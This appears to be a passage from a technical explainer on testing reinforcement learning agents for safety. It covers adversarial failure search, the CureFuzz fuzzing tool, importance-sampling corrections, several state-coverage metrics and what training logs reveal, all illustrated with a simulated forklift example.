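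"Coverage" there means the share of difficult starts from which the trained policy survives, whereas state coverage would also count a state in which the agent crashed every time. A start counts as difficult if training on random starts never solved it but at least one of the tested methods did. Starts that no method solved are excluded, even if a better policy could have survived them.

The researchers also added random network distillation, a novelty bonus, to ordinary training on random starts. It helped slightly, but far less than the chosen starts did. Removing the exploratory starts from their method cut its coverage sharply. Removing the rehearsals made training unstable, so the agent failed from some of the easier starts.

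The method assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. On a floor where grip varies by chance, one safe run might be luck, so the method's only certain evidence would no longer be certain.

### Searching for failures with an adversary

An adversary can also act throughout the run. In *adaptive stress testing*, a second learning agent controls the surroundings. It might decide when a pedestrian steps out, or how much error to add to a distance reading. It earns reward for making the first agent fail, and more reward if the events leading to the failure were likely. If x_t is the disturbance at step t and p(x_t) is its natural probability, the adversary looks for the sequence that ends in failure with the highest value of

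Σ log p(x_t).

Without a penalty for unlikely events, the adversary could cause an accident every time by having ten people jump in front of the forklift. Suppose the forklift hits someone if a pedestrian steps out (one run in 100) while the floor is wet (one in 1,000), and also if three sensors fail together (one in 1,000 each). If these events are independent, the probability of the wet-floor accident is one in 100,000 and that of the triple sensor failure is one in a billion. The adversary should find the wet-floor accident, which is the one the developer most needs to fix. This search doesn't give an overall failure rate, because there may be many other ways to fail.

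Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, observe that recent reinforcement learning methods for finding failures tend to exploit known failures too much and cover the range of possible failures poorly. A log of 500 crashes may therefore contain little variety. Their adversary takes into account how many samples support each part of its model, and it learns from several simulators with different levels of detail. They demonstrated it in a small grid world.

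Feng and colleagues trained virtual drivers with another adversarial method, *dense reinforcement learning*, and set them against a physical car on Michigan's test tracks. Rare events were a problem in this training too, because most of a drive is uneventful. According to Michigan Engineering, the method discards the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps the moments that demand action, such as when a driver runs a red light.

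*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler version that uses a table of values instead of a neural network. Each training run begins in a critical state, a state from which a crash is possible according to models of how automated cars drive. The software drops every uncritical state from the run and links the critical ones on either side. A crash earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, and the learning rule passes this reward back along the shortened chain. The overtaking scenario lasts up to 20 seconds at ten steps a second, so a full run has 200 steps. If only six of them are critical, the rule passes the reward back through six states instead of 200.

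The result is Q(s,a), an estimate of the probability of a crash if another driver makes manoeuvre a in state s. The ideal adversary then chooses each manoeuvre with probability

ψ(a|s) = Q(s,a) φ(a|s) / V(s),

where φ(a|s) is how often human drivers make that manoeuvre in that state, and V(s) is the sum of Q(s,a) φ(a|s) over all manoeuvres. Say the driver ahead brakes hard 1% of the time, which leads to a crash half the time, and otherwise drives on, which leads to a crash once in a thousand. V(s) comes to about 0.006, and the adversary brakes hard about 83% of the time. In uncritical states it drives like anyone else, so the traffic stays realistic until the moment that matters.

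V(s), the *criticality* of the state, is the overall chance of a crash from there in normal traffic. Learning V(s) means predicting crashes from data that contain few of them. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, report that existing predictors tend either to raise too many alarms or to miss critical events. They train their own predictor in stages, increasing the share of critical data each time. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes risk fields as another source of frequent feedback, so that the driving agent can learn without waiting for a crash.

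### CureFuzz: novelty and failure together

The methods described so far search for either new states or failures. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents CureFuzz, a testing tool that searches for both. It adapts *fuzzing*, a standard way to find software bugs by making many small random changes to a program's inputs and checking for crashes. In CureFuzz, the input is a starting situation, such as the positions and angles of all the cars on a map.

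CureFuzz first collects starting situations at random, for two hours in most of the experiments, and then searches for 12 hours. It gives each situation a score,

E = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γr′,

and picks situations with probability proportional to that score. In the formula, r is the total reward the agent earned from that start, so a poor performance raises the score. The term i measures novelty by random network distillation, averaged over every state in the run. The term r′ is the distance between the final states of two runs whose starts differ very slightly, and α, β and γ are scaling constants. CureFuzz alters the chosen situation a little and runs the agent again. If the agent crashes, the tool records the crash. Otherwise it keeps the altered situation for further changes if it was novel enough or if the agent earned less than before.

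The agent's policy stays fixed throughout, so a CureFuzz log records states in which the agent has been tested but not trained.

He and colleagues compared CureFuzz with two earlier tools. MDPFuzz also changes starting situations, but concentrates on those that seem likely to cause a crash and estimates novelty from the density of past states. G-Model uses a generative model to generate situations and measures novelty only by how a run ends. The researchers tested two driving agents in CARLA, one trained by reinforcement learning and one by imitating an expert. They also tested a two-legged walking robot, a group of three agents that must reach landmarks without colliding, and ACAS Xu, a system that steers aircraft away from collisions. Each figure in the table is an average of five repetitions. To measure coverage, they divided each state variable into five ranges, except for the walking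 robot, where they counted sequences of terrain.

| System tested | Coverage, MDPFuzz | Coverage, G-Model | Coverage, CureFuzz | Crashes, MDPFuzz | Crashes, G-Model | Crashes, CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, reinforcement learning | 7.3% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 120 | 158 | 295 |
| Driving, imitation | 6.4% | 6.7% | 7.2% | 86 | 113 | 181 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5.3% | 6.7% | 11% | 183 | 138 | 268 |
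| Three cooperating agents | 0.034% | 0.021% | 0.059% | 52 | 185 | 85 |
| Walking robot | 0.065% | 0.011% | 0.42% | 126 | 281 | 658 |

CureFuzz had the highest coverage on all five systems and found the most crashes on four. Without its novelty term, it found about 46 crashes of the reinforcement-learning driver instead of 295.

Between the two older tools, whichever had higher coverage found fewer crashes on four of the five systems. (The count falls to three with ten ranges per variable, because the tools' coverage order reverses for the reinforcement-learning driver.) The clearest exception to CureFuzz's success is the group of three agents, where G-Model covered the least and found more than twice as many crashes as CureFuzz. G-Model's crashes clustered near the edges of the map, while CureFuzz's were more spread out. A tool can find many failures with very little coverage if it keeps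 returning to the same bad area.

Many of the crashes were also near-duplicates. Even when each variable was divided into 100 ranges, the 268 aircraft collisions fell into only about 17 cells.

The researchers then used the collisions from one run to repair the aircraft system. They worked out by hand what the system should have done in each case, retrained it on those answers and ran CureFuzz again. The tool found 55 collisions, 73% fewer than before. Because the same tool found the collisions and checked the repair, the system may still have collisions that CureFuzz tends to miss.

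### Correcting for deliberate oversampling

All these methods make dangerous states far more common in the log than in the physical world. A developer who wants a failure rate has to undo that distortion, and the usual technique is *importance sampling*. Each failure gets a weight equal to its natural probability divided by its probability in the simulation:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ Fᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

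In this formula, n is the number of runs, and Fᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise. p(xᵢ) is the natural probability of the conditions in that run, and q(xᵢ) is the probability with which the developer simulated them.

Suppose one in 1,000 physical forklift runs takes place on a wet floor. The developer simulates 10,000 runs and makes the floor wet in half of them. Of the 5,000 wet runs, 100 end in failure, and none of the dry runs do. The raw failure rate is 1%, which is far higher than the rate in normal operation. Each wet failure should have a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the 100 failures count as 0.2 of a failure. Dividing by 10,000 runs gives a failure rate of 2 in 100,000.

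Oversampling greatly reduces the number of runs needed for this estimate. Ten thousand runs with natural weather would have included about ten wet floors and probably no failures. The developer would have needed about five million such runs to see 100 failures. An estimate based on 100 failures has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 20% of its value.

That margin assumes that the floor is wet in one run out of 1,000. If the roof leaks and the floor is wet in one run out of 100, the weight should be 0.02 and the true failure rate is 2 in 10,000, ten times the estimate. More simulated runs would narrow the margin but never reveal this mistake, because the wet-floor figure comes from outside the simulator. The simulator saves millions of runs in measuring how often the truck fails on a wet floor, but to measure a wet-floor frequency of one in 1,000 to within 20%, the developer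 would still need records of about 100,000 physical runs.

The dry runs also make the estimate uncertain. A dry failure would have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, so a single one would add 2 in 10,000 to the estimate, ten times the contribution of all 100 wet failures. Concentrating on wet floors has taught the developer a lot about a rare condition but rather little about dry floors, where the truck spends 99.9% of its time.

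When the developer changes several variables independently, their weights multiply. If the developer had also raised the share of heavy loads from one run in ten to one in two, a failure with a heavy load on a wet floor would have a weight of 0.002 × 0.2, or 0.0004. After many such changes, the weights become so uneven that a few runs can determine the estimate. Liu and Feng note that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. An adversary that interferes only at critical moments keeps that number small.

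Importance sampling cannot account for dangers that the simulation leaves out, because it can only reweight failures that occurred. Yang and colleagues showed this with their overtaking scenario, where the adversary needs a model of the car under test to identify critical situations. When they used a model that drove more cautiously than the car itself, the adversary rarely produced the crashes that only the real car was prone to, and the estimate failed to converge on the true crash rate.

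The researchers fixed the problem by combining three models with different driving styles. For one of their simulated cars, ordinary traffic would have taken 123 million tests to give an estimate of the chosen precision. Adversarial traffic based on an equal mixture of the three models took 4.5 million, and tuning the mixture to the car reduced that to 2.8 million. This 44-fold reduction is much smaller than the 10,000-fold (99.99%) reduction in test miles that Michigan Engineering reports for the original method, though the two used different cars and scenarios. The correction still depends on the three models together covering every state that is dangerous for the car, which the developer can't confirm from the adversary's log.

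## Measuring how much of the state space was visited

A simulator's log is a table with one row for each time the agent acted. The Toyota forklift makes 15 decisions a second, so an hour of driving produces 54,000 rows. Developers usually reduce the table to a single coverage percentage, which depends on how they count as well as on where the agent went.

### From log to percentage

The developer first chooses which variables to include, here the forklift's speed, distance to the nearest obstacle, load and floor friction, and divides each into ranges. Speeds up to 4 metres per second could go into ten ranges of 0.4, distances up to 10 metres into ten ranges of one metre, loads up to 2,000 kilograms into five ranges of 400, and friction coefficients from 0.2 to 0.6 into four ranges of 0.1. That gives 10 × 10 × 5 × 4 = 2,000 cells, one for each combination of ranges.

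A program then goes through the log and marks the cell for each row. A row with a speed of 3.3 metres per second, a distance of 4.7 metres, a load of 900 kilograms and a friction coefficient of 0.25 belongs to the ninth speed range, the fifth distance range, the third load range and the wettest grip range. Later visits to the same cell change nothing. *Cell coverage* is then

coverage = visited cells / all cells.

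Suppose the agent has visited every cell except those that combine one of the three highest speeds with one of the two heaviest loads and the wettest floor. That makes six combinations, each at ten possible distances, so 60 cells are unvisited and coverage is 1,940/2,000, or 97%. Yet the truck has never done the most dangerous thing it could do, which is to carry more than 1,200 kilograms at more than 2.8 metres per second on the wettest floor. The formula gives those 60 cells the same weight as 60 cells in which an empty truck drives slowly on dry concrete.

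### The effect of cell size

If the developer halves every range, each cell splits into 2⁴ = 16 smaller ones, for a total of 32,000. The same log of the same driving might then fill 12,800 of them, or 40%.

Splitting every cell into 16 parts can lower coverage but can't raise it, so the new figure could have been anywhere from 6% to 97%. It would have been 6% if the agent had visited only one part of each old cell it reached, and 97% if it had visited all 16.

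He and colleagues measured this effect with CureFuzz. Its coverage for the reinforcement-learning driver was 8.0% with five ranges per variable, 3.4% with ten and about 0.01% with 100. For the three cooperating agents, coverage fell from 0.059% to about one part in a billion billion. Cell size can also change which tool ranks higher. On that driver, MDPFuzz and G-Model swap places at ten ranges and swap back at 100, although their margins of error overlap at both settings. The researchers wrote that the number of ranges has "a major impact" and is hard to choose, so they published results for all three settings.

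Large cells have the opposite fault. They can contain both safe and dangerous states, and one visit to a safe state marks the whole cell as covered. For example, one forklift cell covers speeds of 3.6 to 4 metres per second, distances to the rack of 3 to 4 metres and friction of 0.2 to 0.3. At 3.6 metres per second with friction of 0.3, the truck needs 2.2 metres to stop and doesn't reach the rack. At 4 metres per second with friction of 0.2, it needs 4.1 metres and crashes into a rack 3 metres away.

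The ranges used to divide a state variable can be unequal. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of epidemic control, uses expert knowledge to choose them. A forklift developer could divide the ratio of stopping distance to available distance into ranges with a boundary at 1, above which the forklift can't stop in time. Choosing ranges this way requires knowing in advance what separates safe states from dangerous ones.

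Cells can also be too small for the rate at which the log records rows. At 4 metres per second and 15 rows a second, the truck moves 27 centimetres between rows. If the distance ranges were 10 centimetres wide, the log would have no row for most of the ranges the truck passed through.

### Ranges, boundaries and combinations

The number of cells grows quickly as the developer adds variables. With 20 variables of ten ranges each, there are 10²⁰ cells, and no log could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (2021) describes the more modest goal of covering every pair of ranges from different variables. Twenty variables form 190 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of ranges, so 19,000 tests are always enough. Far fewer are usually needed, because each test covers 190 combinations.

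The general measure is *t-way coverage*. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as the share of valid combinations of *t* values that appear in a dataset. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) explains that a sample with *k* variables contains "k choose t" such combinations, and that continuous variables must first be divided into ranges. Each row of the forklift's log has four variables, so it contains six pairs. When *t* is 4, t-way coverage is the same as cell coverage.

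Two further measures were first used to test the inside of a neural network. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on such measures. To measure *k-multisection coverage*, the tester divides the range between each neuron's lowest and highest output during training into *k* equal sections, then calculates the share of sections that the tests reach. *Boundary coverage* measures how many neurons the tests push outside that range.

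According to the survey, Shi, Yin and Zheng adapted both measures in 2024 to the states and actions of reinforcement learning agents. Their boundary measure shows whether tests reach the edges of the state space. They also proposed a measure for single variables, pairs of variables and larger combinations.

The table shows simple versions of these measures, calculated from the forklift's log. The lowest and highest ranges of each variable count as its boundaries.

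| What the developer counts | Total | In the log | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries of each variable | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Single ranges | 29 | 29 | 100% |
| Pairs of ranges | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| Triples of ranges | 1,300 | 1,294 | 99.5% |
| Cells | 2,000 | 1,940 | 97% |
| Cells after halving every range | 32,000 | 12,800 | 40% |

Measuring coverage by boundaries, single ranges or pairs of ranges does not reveal that the truck has never driven fast with a heavy load on the wettest floor. Each pair of these conditions is covered, because the truck has driven fast on the wettest floor with a light load, fast with a heavy load on drier floors, and slowly with a heavy load on the wettest floor. Ten well-chosen rows would cover all 29 single ranges.

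Coverage is higher when measured by triples than by cells, but the list of missed triples is more useful than the list of missed cells. It has only six entries, all combining high speed, a heavy load and the wettest floor.

If its limits come from training, K-multisection coverage also ignores values outside the range the agent reached there. Shi and colleagues define the state space by the ranges the agent explored during training. If the forklift never exceeded 3 metres per second in training, its speed sections would stop there, and tests could reach every section without a single run at 4 metres per second.

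### Actions, and when to count

A visit to a state provides evidence only about the action the agent took there. If the forklift always brakes when it meets a rack on a wet floor, the log contains no evidence of what steering would have done. *State–action coverage* therefore counts pairs of states and actions. With three levels each of throttle, brake and steering, there are 27 possible actions and, across 2,000 cells, 54,000 pairs. An agent that visited every cell but took only one action in each would cover 2,000 pairs, or 3.7%.

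Algorithms can rank differently on state coverage and state–action coverage. *Neetyabhas* (2026) compared several algorithms that learned public policy in a simulated population, and divided continuous states and actions into ranges. After 750 exploration episodes, the two algorithms with the highest state coverage were not the two with the highest state–action coverage.

That study counted everything an agent visited during training. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) instead trained each policy to explore a maze for 250,000 steps, then measured which cells the finished policy reached in fresh runs. A count over all of training can never fall, so it still includes places the agent entered by accident early on and has avoided since. Counting only the finished policy's visits shows where the agent goes now, but omits older experience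 that may still influence its behaviour.

### Coverage from features

Counting cells requires a list of variables, which a camera image doesn't provide. Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Behavioral Exploration*, use a measure based on *features* instead. The feature vector φ(s) is a list of numbers that summarises state *s*, such as the output of a neural network that has processed an image. For a log *h* of *n* states, they calculate

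Λ(h) = φ(s₁)φ(s₁)ᵀ + … + φ(sₙ)φ(sₙ)ᵀ

and define coverage as

cov(h) = 1 / tr((Λ(h) + λI)⁻¹).

Each product φφᵀ is a matrix, or square table of numbers. I is the identity matrix, λ is a positive constant, and tr means the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. Λ(h) is large in directions of feature space that the agent has visited often and small in directions it has rarely or never visited. Its inverse is largest in the least visited directions, so they contribute most to the sum and lower the coverage.

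When there are finitely many states and each has its own separate feature, the formula reduces to

cov(h) = 1 / Σ 1/(N(s) + λ),

where N(s) again counts visits to state s. Consider 100 visits to four cells, with λ at 1. If the agent visits each cell 25 times, coverage is 6.5. If it visits one cell 97 times and the others once each, coverage is only 0.66. Cell coverage would be 100% in both cases, so the feature-based measure adds information about how evenly the agent explored.

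The score can also favor an agent that misses a cell entirely. An agent that splits its visits 34, 33 and 33 between three of the four cells scores 0.92, compared with 0.66 for the agent that visited all four. Lowering λ to 0.01 reverses the order, with scores of 0.01 and 0.34 respectively. A developer worried about unvisited states therefore needs a small λ. The score also isn't a percentage, because it keeps rising as the agent makes more visits.

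With images, everything depends on whether the network that produces the features can tell apart dangers that look alike.

### Which states to divide by

The forklift's 97% is a share of all 2,000 cells, but a developer might have reason to exclude some. For example, if a speed limiter prevents the truck from entering the 60 unvisited cells, coverage of the 1,940 reachable cells is 100%.

Another developer might count only the states that matter most for safety, say the three highest speeds with the two heaviest loads on the two wettest floors. Of those 120 cells, the log includes the 60 on the second-wettest floor and none on the wettest, so coverage is 50%. All three percentages are correct for the same log, but the 100% holds only as long as the limiter works.

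In *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the reachable states of a simulated surgical robot that has to withdraw a needle from an eye through a fixed entry port. They described the needle's starting position by two angles and an insertion depth, and divided these into a grid of 119 × 119 × 7, or 99,127 cells. They counted a cell as valid only if the needle could pass through the port, its tip would be inside the eye and the motors could put it there, which left 5,075 cells. If they had measured coverage against the whole grid, testing every valid cell would have scored about 5%.

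A valid cell counts as visited if at least one test starts there, whether the test passes or fails, so the researchers added a separate safety check on the needle's whole path. A test fails if the simulation ends abnormally, if the needle tip enters forbidden tissue, or if a straight line between two recorded positions crosses the eye wall outside the entry port. The last condition detects damage that occurs between recordings.

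In one experiment, researchers ran a test in each of the 5,075 valid cells, so coverage was 100%. They grouped the failures by the sequence of regions the needle passed through before its first violation, and found three patterns. A *genetic search*, which repeatedly alters and recombines the test inputs that seem most likely to cause a failure, covered only 11.72% of the cells on average but found those three patterns and four more.

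The comparison is uneven because the genetic search ran 18,412 tests, more than three times as many. One of the patterns it found appeared only once. Random testing with the same number of tests found six patterns at 52% coverage. However, the full sweep tried only one starting position per cell, and Jiang and colleagues point out that different positions in the same cell can fail in different ways. The same problem arises in the forklift cell, which has a safe corner and a fatal corner.

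Their second experiment gives an idea of how much coverage to expect from chance. On a different robot arm, 68,918 random tests covered 63.78% of 68,334 cells. If every test lands in a cell at random, the expected share of visited cells is

1 − e^(−tests/cells),

which comes to 63.5%. The remaining cells were not necessarily harder to reach, since many tests simply landed in cells that already had one. By the same formula, 99% coverage would take about 4.6 times as many tests as cells. A systematic sweep covered everything with 68,334 tests.

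Leaving out unreachable cells makes the percentage easier to interpret, but mistakes about which cells are reachable can hide dangers. Jiang and colleagues warn that such mistakes may exclude critical physical states and distort the coverage estimate.

Wagenmaker and colleagues count only relevant states, which they identify from recordings of expert demonstrators. Their measure includes only features that the demonstrators visit often enough. With a finite list of states, these are the states that the demonstrators visit with at least a chosen probability. This works well for their example of a robot asked to hand over a cup, which should try different cups and not wave its arm about. But it would work badly for finding dangerous states such as forklift skids, which the measure would leave out because expert drivers rarely skid.

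Some comparisons measure coverage relative to the best result. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates position coverage as the share of all grid positions visited, but divides observation coverage by the highest coverage that any of the compared methods achieved. The best method therefore scores 100% on observation coverage even if its agent encountered few of the possible observations.

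### When nobody knows the total

In a file system or a conversation, the developer may not be able to list the possible states. One solution is to estimate their number from how often the agent returns to the same ones. The *Chao1 estimator*, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed, is

estimated total = d + f₁²/(2f₂),

where d is the number of distinct states observed, f₁ is the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Many states seen only once suggest that many others remain unseen.

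*StateCraft* (2026) estimates state coverage for an agent exploring a simulated computer. The training data contained 5,615 distinct states, of which 890 appeared once and 530 twice. These counts imply a total of about 6,362 states, so the data covered an estimated 88%. But in 60 exploration sessions, each with its own simulated file system, the agent reached an average of only 9.6% of the folders. It reached 63% of top-level folders and about 1% of those seven levels down.

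These percentages measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Together they show a limit of the estimator, which can only use repeat visits made by the same method of exploration. If random clicks almost never reach the seventh level, folders there contribute almost nothing to f₁ or f₂. *StateCraft* cautions that the estimate does not establish coverage of all reachable states.

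*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the same estimator to test agents built on language models, such as a customer-support agent that can call software tools. It estimates how many decision paths, or sequences of actions and tool calls, the agent could take. Coverage is the share of that estimated total found so far, and it can fall when a test finds a new path. For example, if testing has found 100 paths, 20 of them once and five of them twice, the estimated total is 140 and coverage is 71%. If the next test finds a new path, the estimated total rises to 145 and coverage drops to 70%.

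For states, Bhardwaj uses a different formula. A state consists of the agent's current position in its program, the values of its variables and a *hash*, a short code calculated from the recent conversation. A conversation can continue in endless ways, so the number of states has no fixed ceiling. Bhardwaj groups similar states together, counts the number n of distinct groups the agent has visited, and defines

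state coverage = 1 − e^(−n/λ).

Here λ is the number of distinct groups that the developer expects for that kind of agent, based on earlier tests. The formula resembles the one for random tests, but n counts distinct groups instead of tests. An agent that visits exactly as many groups as expected scores 63%, and no agent can score 100%. For example, an agent that has visited 50 groups scores 63% if λ is 50, but about 10% if λ is 500. The score is useful for comparing two sets of tests with the same λ, but it doesn't measure what share of the groups the agent visited.

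*AgentAssay* also measures the share of available tools that the agent used, the share of extreme tool settings it tried, and the share of supported language models that the developer tested. An agent that used three of its ten tools has 30% tool coverage. Bhardwaj combines the five measures by multiplying them and taking the fifth root, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero.

The measures Guo and colleagues surveyed include both percentages and open-ended counts. Percentages let testers set a target such as 80%. Counts can include kinds of behaviour that nobody listed in advance, but are harder to interpret. Bhardwaj's formula turns an open-ended count into something that looks like a percentage, but a target of 80% would mean little without the value of λ.

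### Counting situations and behaviour

Developers can also count features of the environment. *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (2025) uses three measures for one virtual world, covering the states of its objects (a door can be open or closed), the connections between objects, and the space the agents have explored. An agent that walked through every accessible room without pressing a button would have complete spatial coverage but would have tested none of the connections between buttons and doors.

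Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, measured the behaviour of simulated pedestrians. A self-driving car drove along a straight 99-metre road while one to five pedestrians moved on or beside the road. Franco-Vivo compared six kinds of pedestrian and ran 500 tests for each kind and group size.

The study used three measures of coverage. *Scenario coverage* concerns the variety of scenes, including the road and everything on it. *Situation coverage* concerns the starting arrangements and conditions that the tests generate, and *action coverage* concerns what the pedestrians do. Scenario coverage added no information beyond situation coverage, so Franco-Vivo focused on situation and action coverage.

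Pedestrians that moved at random had by far the highest action coverage and, in small groups, high situation coverage, but they were the least useful for testing. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. With one pedestrian, 3.8% of the random tests were interesting, compared with 16% of the tests in which the pedestrian was trained by *Q-learning*, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action in each state.

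The coverage gap arose partly because the simulator stopped each test as soon as it became interesting, which gave the more effective pedestrians less time to produce new situations. With five pedestrians, the groups had more similar numbers of interesting tests, and the Q-learning pedestrians had higher situation coverage than the random ones. Coverage would be easier to compare if every test ran for the same length of time.

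### Unlogged variables and memory

Every measure depends on what the developer chose to log. Suppose the forklift has now visited all 2,000 cells, but always with its forks lowered, and the log doesn't include fork height. Coverage is 100%. If the developer adds fork height with three ranges, there are 6,000 cells and coverage falls to 33%. The missing states matter because a forklift tips over more easily with a raised load.

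None of the other measures would have revealed the gap. The table above has no ranges or boundaries for fork height, and the list of pairs doesn't include raised forks at high speed. State–action coverage mixes actions taken at different fork heights, and features calculated from the same four variables can't distinguish those heights. The Chao1 estimator would count a visit with raised forks as a repeat visit to the same cell. If an unlogged variable has m ranges, the true coverage could be as low as the reported figure divided by m.

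Researchers sometimes deliberately leave a variable out of a coverage measure. In its maze experiment, *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* counts only a ball's position, although the full state also includes its velocity, so two visits to the same place at different speeds count as one. This is reasonable for exploring a maze, but measuring only a forklift's position would treat approaching a rack slowly and approaching it at high speed as the same state.

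The agent may also receive less information than the log contains. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* separates position coverage from observation coverage for this reason. Ten aisles can look identical to an agent with a narrow camera view, so it can visit all ten positions but receive only one distinct observation.

Past events can matter as much as missing variables. After ten hard stops, the forklift's brakes are hot and may work less well, so two rows with the same speed, distance, load and grip can have different outcomes. Without a sensor for brake temperature, the developer has to count sequences of cells instead of single cells. With 2,000 cells, there are 4 million sequences of two and 8 billion of three, although most can't occur because a forklift can't jump from standstill to full speed.

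A more practical method is to count the orders in which important events happen. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (2022) extends a measure by Kuhn and Higdon called *t-way sequence coverage*, which counts sequences of t events. If a developer lists ten events, such as a hard stop, a lift of the forks or entry into a wet aisle, there are 720 possible sequences of three different events. A simulator could easily try them all. The list still has to include the events that matter, and counting only sequences of different events leaves out repeated ones, such as ten hard stops in a row.

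The agent can also have a memory. A *recurrent neural network* carries numbers forward from one step to the next, so the agent may brake in a state once and accelerate in the same state later. Guo and colleagues describe DeepStellar, which sorts the network's internal states into groups and measures which groups and which transitions between groups the tests reach. This captures some of the information missing from the environment's log, but the developer needs access to the network's internal numbers.

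Bhardwaj includes memory by adding a hash of the recent conversation to the state. Since changing one word normally changes the hash, almost every conversation would count as new unless the developer grouped similar states. If the grouping ignores the conversation, an agent that has just promised a customer a refund counts as being in the same state as one that has just refused one.

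## What developers can read from the training record

A forklift agent can visit a cell thousands of times and still crash there after training. Coverage shows only that the agent visited the cell. A developer also needs to know whether those visits changed the policy and whether the finished policy handles the cell correctly.

### How experience gets lost

How much a visit to a state affects the policy depends on the learning algorithm. PPO, the algorithm used to train the Toyota forklift, goes over each new batch of experience a few times and then discards it. Other algorithms use *experience replay*, which keeps recent steps in a replay buffer and updates the policy on random samples from it. At 15 decisions a second, a buffer of a million steps holds about 18.5 hours of driving. If the software draws 256 steps for an update after every decision, it uses each step 256 times on average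 before newer steps replace it.

A thousand simulated trucks would fill the same buffer in 67 seconds. If the software makes one update each time all the trucks have acted, it uses each step only 0.256 times on average. The chance that it never uses a particular step is then about e^(−0.256), or 77%. The policy has probably learned nothing directly from a cell that one truck entered for a single step, but the cell still counts as covered.

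Even the steps that the software trains on may have little effect. In *RLInspect*, Kalra, Singh and Jose (2024) tested a training-inspection tool on an agent that balances a pole on a moving cart. The tool plots the states used for training next to those the agent only visited. The two plots matched closely, which the researchers took as a sign that the agent had trained effectively on every state it had met. But the agent's performance dropped around episodes 650 to 670. For several episodes its *gradients*, the corrections that training applies to the network, were almost zero, so the states used for training could hardly change the policy.

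Later training can also undo what a visit taught. A neural network uses the same internal numbers in every state, so an update from one cell alters the agent's behaviour in others. This helps the agent cope with states it has never met, but it can also erase skills, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. In *SteerUMI*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot from human demonstrations. In one comparison, they added a round of training with new demonstrations meant to correct the robot's weak points, mixing old and new data in equal parts to limit forgetting. The extra round still cut the robot's success rate from 80% to 40% at folding clothes and from 40% to 15% at stacking cubes.

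An agent can also lose and regain the same skill repeatedly. Hernandez, Denamganai and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, trained agents to play a ten-round version of rock, paper, scissors against copies of themselves. They saved copies of the policy at intervals and played them against each other. When the agent always trained against its latest self, each copy tended to beat the one just before it, but most alternated between winning and losing against the others. If training had only added skill, every copy would have beaten all the older ones.

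Finally, an agent may learn from every visit to a cell without ever finding out what to do there. Suppose the forklift always brakes hard from high speed and throws off its load. It can learn that hard braking is bad, and perhaps to avoid the cell, but it has never tried the gentle braking that would have worked.

### What to log

To tell these cases apart, the developer needs visit counts for each stage of training, the number of times the software used each step in an update, and test results for the final policy in each cell. Saved copies of the policy from earlier stages also help the developer distinguish a skill the agent lost from one it never had.

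Kalra and colleagues' tool measures whether training changed the policy by comparing the policy's action probabilities in a fixed set of states before and after each update. It averages the result over the set, but a forklift developer could record it separately for each cell. The tool also calculates the agent's confidence, which is highest when the policy gives all its probability to one action, even if that action is wrong.

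To test the final policy, developers start it many times from different points within each cell. Testing 2,000 cells 100 times each takes 200,000 runs. If each run lasts 20 seconds, a thousand simulators running in real time can finish them in a little over an hour.

The table shows five cells from an imaginary training run. In each, the rack is nine to ten metres ahead, so the truck has room to stop. The software draws each visit 0.256 times on average, as in the example above.

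| Conditions | Visits, first half of training | Visits, second half | Draws for updates | Safe runs out of 100, halfway policy | Safe runs out of 100, final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, light load, dry floor | 20,000 | 60,000 | 20,480 | 97 | 100 |
| Fast, light load, wet floor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 41 |
| Medium speed, light load, wet floor | 900 | 0 | 230 | 94 | 38 |
| Fast, heavy load, dry floor | 400 | 800 | 307 | 0 | 0 |
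| Medium speed, medium load, dry floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 98 |

The agent visited 80% of these cells, but the final policy is reliable in only two, one of which the agent never visited. In that cell, medium loads on a dry floor, the policy works because the agent learned from similar cells. The software never selected any of the three visits at high speed on the wet floor for training. At medium speed on that floor, the agent learned to stop safely but lost the skill after it stopped going there. With a heavy load at high speed, it threw the load off every time.

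### Heat maps and projections

Most developers plot the log before they read its rows. A *heat map* divides a plane into squares and colours each one by the number of visits. If the axes are the warehouse's length and width, a developer can quickly notice an aisle the truck never enters or a corner where it keeps circling. If the axes are speed and floor grip, the map shows whether the truck has driven fast on a wet floor, but not whether it was carrying anything at the time. A few squares with very high counts can make a square with 50 visits look unvisited, unless the colours follow a logarithmic scale.

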